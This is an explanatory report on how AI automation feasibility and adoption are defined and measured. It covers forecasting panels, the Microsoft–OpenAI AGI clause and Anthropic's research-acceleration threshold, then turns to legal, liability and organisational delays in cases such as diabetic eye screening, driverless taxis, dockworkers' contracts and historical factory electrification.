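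The model rated whether current technology could take over a substantial share of the labour in a task under a particular country's conditions. The share of tasks that met this test ranged from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. In low-income countries, 43.2% of the ratings changed from "exposed" to "not exposed" when they were based on the country's own conditions instead of those in the United States, compared with 6.7% in high-income countries.

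The same task can be feasible to automate in one country but not in another, even with identical technology. For example, software can't match invoices where they exist only on paper. A definition that covers the whole world's work, as Karnofsky's jobs route does, therefore needs to say which countries' conditions apply. The atlas can't show when AI could do the work alone, because it counts partial automation and includes simple rule-following software as well as AI.

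Using several language models as judges wouldn't remove the risk of error because, as Garg and colleagues note, models can agree for the same wrong reasons. The researchers therefore compared the ratings with firms' reported use of AI. Adding the country-specific ratings improved predictions of that use in 19 of 23 countries. The ratings were also associated with patterns in the use of Claude across 95 countries, though the association was about a tenth as strong for individual tasks as for broad kinds of work (0.02 against 0.19).

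Comparing feasibility ratings with actual use is a sensible check, but a strange one, because if AI could do a task and nobody used it for that task, an accurate rating would look like a mistake. Adjusting the ratings until they matched actual use would turn them into a measure of adoption.

Wan and colleagues had a language model simulate workers using a chatbot, and estimated how much time the chatbot would save on each task. People made little use of Claude for 79.4% of the tasks with substantial predicted savings. Either the simulation was too optimistic or workers had yet to adopt AI for these tasks, and usage figures alone are not enough to determine which.

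### What a panel will say

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters", people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Some of its questions use intersubjective resolution, meaning that a panel's opinion at a later date decides the answer. This method suits questions that have no agreed measurement, since a panel can still vote on them.

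Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes a question of this kind about AGI. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the year in which they expected this if it happened. AGI here means a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, with 2025 performance as the standard.
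- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The cost condition is much looser than those in the AI Impacts surveys or Open Philanthropy's contest. An AI that cost $150 an hour could qualify for work that a person does for $30, although few employers would buy it. But the AI must be "commercially available", which excludes a system that a company keeps for its own staff.

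The median expert put the chance of such a majority at 80%, and the median year was 2050. Those forecasts are about the panel's opinion, which could lag behind the technology. If a qualifying system went on sale in 2035 and the panel argued about it until 2038, the correct answer would be 2038. The panel might also agree too early, after an impressive demonstration.

Panelists may not all vote on the same question. A footnote to the results describes the milestone as the first year in which commercial AI beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a much higher standard than the 90th percentile in the main definition, so a panelist who followed the footnote might vote no when the main definition required a yes.

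#### A share of votes is not a probability

A forecast of opinion is easily confused with a forecast of events. An earlier LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would later choose each one as the best match for reality. The average expert expected 23% to choose the rapid scenario. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen.

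Two experts with very different beliefs could give that answer. In this invented example, both think 80% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario if it happened, but they disagree about how many would choose it by mistake.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rapid scenario happens | 5% | 25% |
| Share of the panel choosing it if it happens | 80% | 80% |
| Share of the panel choosing it if it does not | 20% | 4% |
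| Expected share of the panel | 23% | 23% |

Expert A's figure is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20%, and Expert B's is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 4%. Both equal 23%, although B thinks the scenario is five times as likely as A does.

Online critics pointed out the error in November 2025, including the pseudonymous blogger titotal, who published a full explanation. The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The AGI question avoids this mistake because it asks for a probability directly. But the answer is still the probability of a vote, and a reader who quotes it as an 80% chance of AGI leaves out the vote.

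### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and for several years the two companies' agreement gave Microsoft rights only to technology that fell short of AGI. OpenAI's board would use the definition in OpenAI's Charter to decide when the company had reached AGI.

OpenAI alone could decide whether it had reached AGI. By declaring AGI, it could have withheld its best systems from Microsoft, its largest investor. Microsoft had a strong incentive to dispute such a declaration, and lawyers would then have had to argue over whether the word "outperform" in OpenAI's Charter requires deployment.

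In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test for AGI the year before. Under the reported test, OpenAI would reach AGI when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. An accountant can check profits more easily than a board can check whether AI outperforms people at most valuable work. However, the reported wording required only that the systems *could* generate the money, so the companies might still have disagreed about a system that had not yet earned it.

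The companies changed the arrangement again in October 2025, so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They also made the ruling less important by letting Microsoft keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods and its share of OpenAI's revenue still depended partly on the panel. The announcement did not include the standard the experts would apply.

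The clause lasted only six more months in that form. Under an amendment in April 2026, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030 regardless of what its technology achieves. After trying a board, a sum of money and a panel, the companies settled on a fixed date. Presumably neither wanted billions of dollars to depend on a contested definition, although they had other commercial reasons to renegotiate.

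### Anthropic's doubling threshold

One of Anthropic's safety thresholds depends on the company's own judgement. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safety precautions it will take as its models become more capable, and one trigger is "dramatically accelerated progress" due to AI. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the July 2026 version of the policy sets two conditions for this trigger. Anthropic must observe or expect that its models' capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

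Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, puts this more simply as two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.)

Anthropic can at least try to measure the rate of progress. Attributing that progress to AI requires a counterfactual estimate of how fast the same researchers would have progressed without AI.

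#### The rulings so far

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the survey was small and its questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in a private version of the same report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in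 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its planned share sale to say that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Three days later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks of access to the company's data and staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

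The main public evidence is an index that combines benchmark scores. On this index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. The estimate therefore doesn't clearly show whether the speedup is above or below 2.

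Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had not said so. Later in November, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) still cited the amended prospectus for Anthropic's position.

#### What counts as AI's share

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now exactly twice as fast as before, AI alone would have raised the rate from 1 to 1.8, which is less than a doubling. Anthropic has then met the policy's requirement if the overall rate only has to double with AI as plausibly the main cause, but not if AI has to account for the whole doubling. The two conditions as Cotra describes them fit the first reading better, but the answer can depend heavily on how a word like "attributable" is interpreted.

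Doubling the rate of progress is also very different from doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra explains why with a simple model in which AI capabilities grow through better algorithms and more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three to double the total from two units to four, so progress on algorithms must triple.

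Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the supply of experiments stays the same, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times, which she raises to about 10 because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use them up.

This is close to what Anthropic's staff say. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those using the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A threshold of doubled productivity would have been met well before a threshold of doubled progress. The agreement between the two figures only weakly supports either, because Cotra chose her assumptions loosely and METR had criticised self-reports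 of this kind in May.

### Private evidence and interested judges

Outsiders can't reproduce much of this, because the systems that matter most are often unreleased. Three of the models behind METR's estimate finished training between July and October 2026, and Anthropic had not released them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi observes that someone who looked only at the public models could argue that the rate of progress hadn't changed, apart from one jump, but that argument fails once the internal models are included.

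METR could publish only part of the evidence it saw, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, including much of the reasoning about AI's share of the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of where it stands against its policy. The risk of helping other companies go faster is a serious safety argument, but it would apply to every future ruling of this kind, so the public would always have to take the most important evidence on trust.

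The people who hold the evidence usually have something to gain from the decision, though it isn't always obvious which decision would benefit them. Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to costly precautions and attracts regulators' attention, which gives it a reason to decide late. But a company about to sell shares might also want investors to know that its research has doubled in speed. In August, at least, the public report leaned toward caution. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

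METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, but it depends on those companies for access and for free use of their models. This could make METR reluctant to offend them. In this case, METR published a higher estimate than the company's own, which is some evidence of independence.

The other judges have interests too. OpenAI sells the kind of models that GDPval measures, although the first edition put a competitor's model at the top. A worker who rates AI's attempts at her own job may not want them to be good, and an expert on a panel may have spent years predicting that AGI is near or far. Blind comparison, as in GDPval, reduces these biases because judges can't easily favour the AI's work if they don't know which work it is, but this method isn't possible when a company judges the speed of its own research.

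Companies voluntarily and sporadically disclose how much research they have handed over to AI, and each uses its own measures. A planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped partway through METR's assessment. Pistillo and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose that a US government centre set common measures and that independent or government assessors verify what companies report. Companies would then have less control over the measure, the evidence and the date of the ruling on whether AI could do the work.

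## How do law and liability delay automation that already works?

Even when everyone agrees that AI can do a task, a law, a contract or the fear of a lawsuit can keep a person doing it. In the hypothetical invoice example, the signature rule delayed automation by two years. Real rules have caused delays of about a year to more than a decade, and some have no end date.

### Permission and payment for an eye test

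Diabetes can damage the retina. Regular eye exams find the damage early enough to prevent most of the resulting blindness, but many patients never have an exam. IDx-DR, from a company now called Digital Diagnostics, uses photographs of the retina taken in an ordinary clinic to determine whether the patient should see an eye specialist. In its main trial, it detected 87.2% of the patients who had the disease and cleared 90.7% of those who did not.

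The company finished that trial in 2017, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it to sell the system in April 2018. Reuters' *U.S. FDA approves AI device to detect diabetic eye disease* (2018) describes it as the first device the FDA authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. The regulator therefore took about a year at most, which is short compared with the delays that followed.

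A clinic also needs somebody to pay for the test. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Abràmoff, Roehrenbeck and colleagues, 2022) describes how that happened. American doctors bill insurers with standard codes, and the panel that issues them created one for this test in May 2019, which came into use in January 2021. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, set a national payment of $45 to $64 a test from January 2022, nearly four years after the FDA's decision.

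Use of the test then stayed almost flat. *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024) describes a study of the records of about 5 million American patients with diabetes. Doctors billed for the AI test 58 times per 100,000 patients in 2021 and 58.6 times in 2023. In total, about 0.09% of the patients had it. The records come from 62 healthcare organisations and may not represent the whole country, but the true share would have to be hundreds of times higher to change the conclusion that few patients get the test. Over the same period, older forms of remote imaging, in which a person reads the photographs, grew by 185%. Abràmoff and colleagues, whose group includes the system's maker, wrote in 2022 that the system had been "widely implemented", which is true only if the phrase refers to the number of clinics that own one.

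The price may explain part of this. The company started from the roughly $175 that Medicare typically paid for an eye specialist's examination and an estimate that only 30% of patients had one. For the same total spending, every patient could have a test that cost 175 × 0.3 = $52.50, and the company charged $55. By 2023 the national payment had fallen to $40.28, according to Eyes On Eyecare (2025). A clinic that paid $55 and received $40.28 would lose nearly $15 on each test, before paying for the camera and for connecting the system to the clinic's records. Not every clinic faced that loss, because the company could also charge by volume and private insurers often pay more than Medicare.

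A national payment does not seem to decide whether a medical AI service spreads. Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* counts 4,135 Medicare claims for all AI services in 2018 and 157,956 in 2023. The eye test was the only service on Manatt's list with a standard national payment in 2023, which Manatt puts at $45.75. Regional contractors set the prices of the others, including the heart tests that account for most of the patients. Part of the growth may come from one large clinical trial, but doctors clearly adopted some AI services with less settled payment rules much faster than the eye test.

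By contrast, Scotland's national screening service uses software in place of the first human grader, and people look only at the images the software flags as suspicious. *Artificial Intelligence and Corneal Confocal Microscopy*, a 2022 review, reports that this cut manual grading by more than 35% and that no other part of the United Kingdom had done the same.

The question of whether this test was feasible would therefore resolve in 2017 or 2018, while the question of whether it does at least half of all screening in the United States would still be open. Law and payment rules can explain the delay until January 2022, but not much of the delay after that, when the test was legal and had a national price but still reached fewer than one patient in a thousand a year.

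### A person in the driver's seat

The law is holding back driverless taxis even though they already have many customers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, sold about 50,000 rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 a week by early 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. In September 2026, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, according to state regulator data reported in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

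Whether a resident can hail a driverless taxi depends on the state and sometimes the city. Some of the rules below come from *Highly automated vehicles*, a table of state laws kept by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS).

| Place | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| California | No licensed driver needed in a highly automated car; insurance of at least $5 million; no driverless Waymo cars on freeways since November |
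| Arkansas | A licensed driver must be in the car for the first six months of a company's programme |
| District of Columbia | Testing only, at first with a test operator in the car |
| Philadelphia | Waymo may test, but only with a safety driver behind the wheel |
| New York City | No service; the mayor, the taxi lobby and unions oppose it |
| Massachusetts | No service; the governor dropped a provision that would have legalised it |
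| Minneapolis | Testing; a council proposal would require a paid driver within reach of the controls |

These rules had motives besides safety. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) attributes the company's exclusion from the city to political opposition. Waymo was operating in ten other cities at the time. In Massachusetts, the governor had planned to legalise driverless ride-hailing in a bill meant to attract investment. She dropped the plan after pressure from labour leaders, including those of a union representing more than 70,000 app drivers (Wilkins, 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*). A sponsor of the Minneapolis proposal said it would protect immigrant workers from losing their jobs to automation.

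Under that proposal, as described in Jalopnik's *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*, the car could do all the driving, but a licensed driver would have to sit in it and earn at least the minimum wage. AI could then drive 100% of taxi miles without replacing any of taxi drivers' working hours, so the measured level of automation would depend on whether it is counted in miles or hours.

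California's freeway ban on driverless Waymo cars was a judgement about the technology itself, rather than a political obstacle to a finished technology. On 5 November 2026, three of the cars drove into a construction zone. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo said the construction zone encounters caused no injuries or collisions. The company still stopped commercial freeway rides in every market, including those where no regulator had told it to.

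Philadelphia is also a mixed case. Waymo needs permission to remove the safety driver, but its spokesman also told PhillyVoice's *After testing in Philly for more than a year* (2026) that the cars there "are not yet configured for fully autonomous driving". Even if Pennsylvania changed its rule tomorrow, passengers would still have to wait. Supervised testing lasted 14 to 15 months in Atlanta and in Dallas, where the company now operates without drivers, which gives a rough idea of how long the wait might be.

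#### Trucks

In spring 2025, Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the cab. Texas allowed this, but California at the time banned driverless vehicles of that weight from its public roads, even for testing.

Within weeks, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, not a government. Aurora agreed to the request, although it said that the observer would not drive and that safety did not depend on having one. A cautious business partner can stop a company from running trucks with an empty cab, just as a cautious law can.

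Some rules delay automation only because regulators assumed every truck would have a driver. Federal regulations require the driver of a truck that stops on a highway to set out warning devices like reflective triangles within ten minutes, which a truck with nobody in it cannot do. A regulator can replace such a rule with an equivalent, such as flashing lights on the cab, but someone first has to notice the problem, apply for the change and wait for an answer.

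### A bet on cars that drive anywhere

In 2022 the programmers John Carmack and Jeff Atwood bet $10,000, payable to charity, on whether fully autonomous cars will be "commercially available for passenger use in major cities" by 1 January 2030. Carmack bet that they will be. Atwood's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* sets out the terms, which combine a capability condition with an adoption condition.

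The capability condition is Level 5 on the standard scale of driving automation. Atwood summarizes this as a car that performs all driving tasks under all conditions, except in natural disasters or emergencies, while the passenger only chooses a destination. The adoption condition is commercial availability in "any of the top 10 most populous cities" in the United States. Waymo already operates in six of the ten: Los Angeles, Houston, Phoenix, San Antonio, San Diego and Dallas. Carmack has not won, because the service works only within limited areas. A report for the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) cites Waymo as an example of Level 4 and says that Level 5 is not yet available to consumers.

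"Commercially available" is a weak adoption condition. One small company selling rides in one of the ten cities might be enough to meet it, but the sale must be legal. If a manufacturer finished a true Level 5 car in 2028 and every one of the ten cities, or its state, refused to allow it until 2031, Carmack would lose despite being right about the technology. Atwood would win because of the law, although he explains that he bet against because he thinks people underestimate how difficult fully autonomous driving is.

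The freeway ban raises a harder problem for the bet's judge. A car that may not use freeways cannot drive its passengers everywhere, but Level 5 describes what a car is able to do, so a legal restriction alone would not lower its level. An incident such as the one on 6 November would be relevant to the level, and the judge would have to decide whether police slowing the traffic is an "emergency", which the terms excuse, or an ordinary driving condition, which they do not.

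Without the commercial condition, the bet would be about when someone builds a Level 5 car. That would probably be much harder to settle, because a company's claims about a car are hard to check when the public cannot ride in it.

### Licences to prescribe and to counsel

Driving laws can require a person in the car. Professional licensing laws go further and make it an offence for anyone without a licence to do certain work, however well they do it. Software has no licence, so a state has to make an exception before AI can do the work alone.

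In January 2026, Utah allowed a start-up called Doctronic to use AI to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions, through a state office that can suspend particular rules for companies testing AI. The trial covers routine renewals and excludes drugs with a high risk of abuse. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and after that the system can renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one.

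It is hard to say when the technology was ready, because a company could not show that its software renewed prescriptions safely on its own until some state allowed it to. The law therefore delays the evidence as well as the use. Anyone who required real renewals as proof could not date feasibility before 2026, even if software had been able to do the work in 2024.

Illinois, by contrast, passed a law in August 2025 that bars AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions, but lets licensed therapists use it for support such as scheduling and notes. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. Nevada had passed a similar restriction earlier that summer. The Illinois law does not show that regulation delays working automation, because there is far less agreement that AI can safely treat a depressed patient than that it can renew a blood pressure prescription.

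Even the ban's effect on adoption depends on what counts as adoption. People in Chicago can still describe their troubles to a general-purpose chatbot that isn't sold as a therapist. If enough of them do that instead of seeing a professional, AI will have taken over part of therapists' work while providing no licensed therapy. An adoption question would capture this change only if it were based on what people do when they are unhappy rather than on professional services.

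### The dockworkers' contract

A private agreement can have the same effect as a ban. In October 2024, dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts went on strike for three days over pay and automation. Their six-year contract, which union members ratified in February 2025, rules out fully automated terminals until it expires at the end of September 2030. Employers can introduce some semi-automated equipment if they also guarantee jobs.

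The technology is decades old. Driverless vehicles have moved containers at a terminal in Rotterdam since 1993, and Shanghai and Qingdao opened highly automated terminals in 2017. Los Angeles and Long Beach also have automated terminals, but a different union's contract prohibits automating the same work in New Jersey.

Unlike most laws, this contract has an end date. A fully automated terminal could open under its successor in late 2030 at the earliest, more than a decade after Qingdao's, and the union will presumably ask for the same clause again. Even without the clause, some terminals might not automate, since the equipment is expensive and a port that handles little traffic may never recover the cost. The contract therefore shows that terminals cannot fully automate before late 2030, but not how many would if they could.

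### Who pays when the machine is wrong?

Liability often leads employers to keep a person in a job that software could do, even when no rule requires one. Suppose software reads a medical scan as accurately as a doctor does. If a doctor signs the report and it is wrong, the patient knows whom to sue, the court knows how to judge a doctor's carelessness, and the doctor's insurer pays. If nobody signs, the patient may sue the clinic for relying on the software or the maker for selling it, and neither the clinic nor the maker can be sure how a court would rule. The maker's contract may also leave the risk with the clinic. The clinic can avoid these problems by paying a doctor to sign.

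A firm that can pass the cost of undetected mistakes to a professional's insurer has a good reason to keep paying for the professional's signature, even if the professional catches no errors. Better software reduces the number of mistakes but does not settle who pays for the rest, so firms may still want the signature after they no longer need the professional's skill.

*Artificial Intelligence in Ophthalmology*, a 2025 survey of eye doctors in Switzerland, found that legal, liability and data-protection concerns were among the most frequently reported barriers to AI, alongside mistrust of its accuracy and lack of training. The barriers doctors report may differ from the ones that actually hold them back.

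The most direct way to remove the signature is for somebody else to accept the liability, as the manufacturer of the eye test IDx-DR does. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, calls this "an innovative but exceptional arrangement". Abràmoff and colleagues note that the American Medical Association's policy requires the creators of autonomous AI to take responsibility for its performance. A maker that agrees has to charge enough for the test to cover the lawsuits. IDx-DR is still not widely used, so liability was evidently not the only barrier.

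Driverless taxis avoid much of the liability problem because one company builds the driving system, runs the fleet and sells the ride. There is no independent professional to blame, and the state can require the company to carry enough insurance, as California does.

#### Does signed work count as automated?

Suppose a doctor used to spend ten minutes on each prescription renewal. AI now prepares everything, and she spends 30 seconds reading it and signing, which is 95% less labour. Renewals would count as automated under a definition based on whether AI does most of the work, but not under the AI Impacts definitions, which require "unaided" machines, as long as the signature is a real part of the task.

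Whether a doctor's signature is a real part of renewing a prescription depends on what would happen without it. If she changes one renewal in 50 and is usually right to do so, AI alone would do the task worse. If she has signed 10,000 without changing any, her signature only adds someone who can be held liable. In that case, it is reasonable to say that AI *can* do the whole task unaided, even though a person is still involved. Utah's review of the first 250 renewals can provide this kind of evidence, because it shows how often doctors disagree with the system.

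An adoption definition can avoid this question if it is based on the hours people still spend on a task. By that measure, the doctor's renewals are 95% automated and the Minneapolis taxi would be 0% automated, even though in both cases the law or the threat of a lawsuit keeps one person involved.

### One question, three readings of the law

Suppose a forecasting platform had asked when AI would be able to do a taxi driver's job in New York City with no human in the car. Because the question does not mention the law, the answer in December 2026 depends on what the person resolving the question assumes about the law.

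| Assumption about the law | What the judge has to establish | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The law as it stands | Whether a company may carry passengers in New York without a driver | Not yet |
| A permissive law | Whether the cars could do the work if New York allowed it | 2026, for most trips |
| Permission in at least one country | When any country first let AI do this work | 2020 |

The easiest ruling is to apply the law as it stands. New York does not allow driverless taxi service, so AI is not "able" to do the job there in the sense that matters to a taxi driver or her employer. The question stays open however much the technology improves.

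A judge who sets the law aside still has to infer from other evidence whether the cars can do a taxi driver's job. Waymo's half a million paid rides a week, many of them in Los Angeles and San Francisco, are strong evidence that its cars can handle busy city streets. The evidence on snow is weaker. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reports that the company opened its service to the public in Denver only in September 2026, so a cautious judge might want to see a winter there first. She might also hold that the job includes freeway trips, in which case the November ban is evidence that the cars can't yet do it. She could defend a ruling of 2026 if the cars need to handle only most trips, or "not yet" if they must handle all of them.

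Under one reading, permission in at least one country is enough. Waymo's taxi service began in the Phoenix area in 2018, at first with staff in most cars. It opened rides with nobody at the wheel to the public in 2020, so the United States had allowed the work by then. A judge can look this date up, which makes the reading attractive to a platform. But driving on wide, dry streets in suburban Arizona is weak evidence about driving in Manhattan in January, so the date answers a different question from the one about New York.

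This last problem mostly disappears for work that varies little from place to place. Retinas look alike in Glasgow and Iowa, so permission in one country is good evidence that the software could do the job in another. For the eye test, American law as it stands gives 2018, when the FDA authorised the software. A permissive reading gives 2017, and the one-country reading gives 2018 or earlier, depending on whether Scotland's partly automated grading counts. The three dates are close because the regulator acted quickly, whereas for taxis in New York they may never converge.

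A platform that wants to measure capability can therefore use the one-country reading, which is easier to check, for work that does not depend on where it is done. For other work, it needs the permissive reading, which requires judgement to apply.

### Do bans last?

The cases so far involve single occupations. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) take seriously the possibility that regulation could prevent AI from raising the growth of the whole world economy about tenfold, to more than 30% a year. Governments could restrict very large training runs, require human supervision when AI does certain work, for example in courtrooms and hospitals, or use intellectual property law to withhold training data. Limits on training or data would delay both the feasibility date and adoption, while a rule about hospitals would delay adoption but barely change the feasibility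 date.

They still think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, for three reasons. Countries that give up AI would fall behind rivals economically and perhaps militarily. The potential gains are so large that companies and governments would have strong incentives to repeal the rules or get around them. And as algorithms and chips improve, training a capable system becomes cheaper, so enforcing a limit requires watching more people more closely. They think AI is more like nuclear weapons, which have spread despite some cooperation between governments, than nuclear power, which regulation has restrained much more successfully.

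Their historical evidence is Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology to itself. From the 1780s, England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took out machines, blueprints and workers anyway, and the government repealed the bans in the 1840s.

This example supports the claim that a country cannot keep a valuable technology from its rivals. It is weaker evidence that a country cannot sustain a ban on using the technology at home, such as a ban on driverless taxis, because English mill owners were using the machines the whole time. A closer parallel would be a country that banned steam power in its own factories and then lifted the ban because its neighbours grew rich.

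Competition between jurisdictions also puts much more pressure on some bans than on others. If one country forbids AI to write software, customers can buy software from another, and the country loses its software industry. If Massachusetts bans driverless taxis, passengers lose money and time, but the state's drivers don't lose customers, because passengers can't use taxis in another state instead. Ports fall in between, because shippers can pay more to send some cargo through another coast. Bans are therefore likely to last longest on local services that people have to receive in person, such as driving, nursing and teaching.

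The evidence from taxis is mixed. Waymo went from about 10 cities in June 2026 to about 15 by October, so permission is spreading. Massachusetts put its provision into a bill meant to attract investment, which looks like competition for that investment, but then the union won. No city has yet had to choose between protecting its taxi drivers and avoiding a large, visible loss of income.

Even if Erdil and Besiroglu are right, their conclusion is consistent with an adoption lag of 15 years. They accept that regulation may delay AI's economic effects, and reject only the idea that it will probably hold growth at its historical rate for several decades. A 15-year lag could account for most of the time until explosive growth begins, though it would hardly affect a forecast of whether such growth will happen this century.

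#### When a ban never ends

If New York permanently banned AI taxis, the question "When will AI carry half of New York's taxi passengers?" would never resolve. The question "When will AI be able to drive taxis in New York as well as people do?", with the law set aside, would still resolve once the cars were good enough.

AI can still meet the threshold in a broader question despite some bans, if the threshold is low enough. Suppose that places with 30% of the world's taxi rides permanently forbid driverless cars. AI can still provide half of all rides if it takes 71% of the rides everywhere else (0.5 / 0.7), but it can never provide 90%.

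The possibility of a permanent ban also delays a forecaster's median date, even if she thinks a ban is less likely than not. Suppose she believes that, without a ban, the half-share in New York is equally likely to come in any year from 2031 to 2050, which makes her median 2040. If she allows a 40% chance that the city never permits the cars, only 60% of her probability is spread over those twenty years, and the total does not reach 50% until 2047. With a 60% chance of a permanent ban, the total never reaches 50%, so she has no median date, even if she expects the cars to be able to do the job next year.

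## How long do organisations take to adopt automation that already works?

Even when automation is legal, affordable and reliable, organisations can take decades to adopt it. Economic historians have measured this delay for several older technologies, but forecasters disagree about whether AI will follow the same pattern. Sarma and colleagues attribute differences between AGI timelines to three disagreements, about how quickly AI will diffuse, what the limits of current methods are, and how quickly capabilities will improve.

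### Electric motors in factories

Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David reported that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. Their share reached about half around 1920. The large gains in productivity came during the 1920s, about four decades after the power station opened.

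Much of the delay in electrifying factories came from the buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Every machine had to stand near a shaft, and the shafts kept turning even when only one machine was in use. Owners who switched to electricity often replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some power but didn't change how the work was done.

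Factories gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the rest, and move into lighter single-storey buildings. But an owner with a working steam plant had little reason to scrap it, so growing industries that were building new factories anyway tended to switch first. David linked about half of the speedup in manufacturing productivity growth between the 1910s and the 1920s to the spread of electric motors.

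Slow organisations explain only part of the forty-year delay. Electricity was expensive until large utilities spread, so a definition of feasibility that includes cost would put the starting date later than 1882 for many factories. Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues found in *New Technologies, Productivity, and Jobs* (2020) that electrification affected some manufacturing industries quite differently from others. The delay also varied, so a single lag for electrification is an average over very different cases.

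### Telephone operators

Almon Strowger patented an automatic telephone switch in 1891, and the first exchange to use one opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892. AT&T, which ran most of the American network, began to automate only in the late 1910s. Between 1920 and 1940 it replaced operators with mechanical switches in more than half of the network, and it closed its last manual exchange in 1978.

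The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross asked why AT&T took so long to replace its telephone operators with automatic switching in *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation* (2021). Operators once made up more than half of AT&T's workforce, and nearly every other part of the business had developed around the manual switchboard. Before the company could remove the operators, it had to change its equipment, numbering and billing, and customers needed telephones with dials. Automatic switching was also profitable only in large markets at first, so AT&T automated big cities long before small towns.

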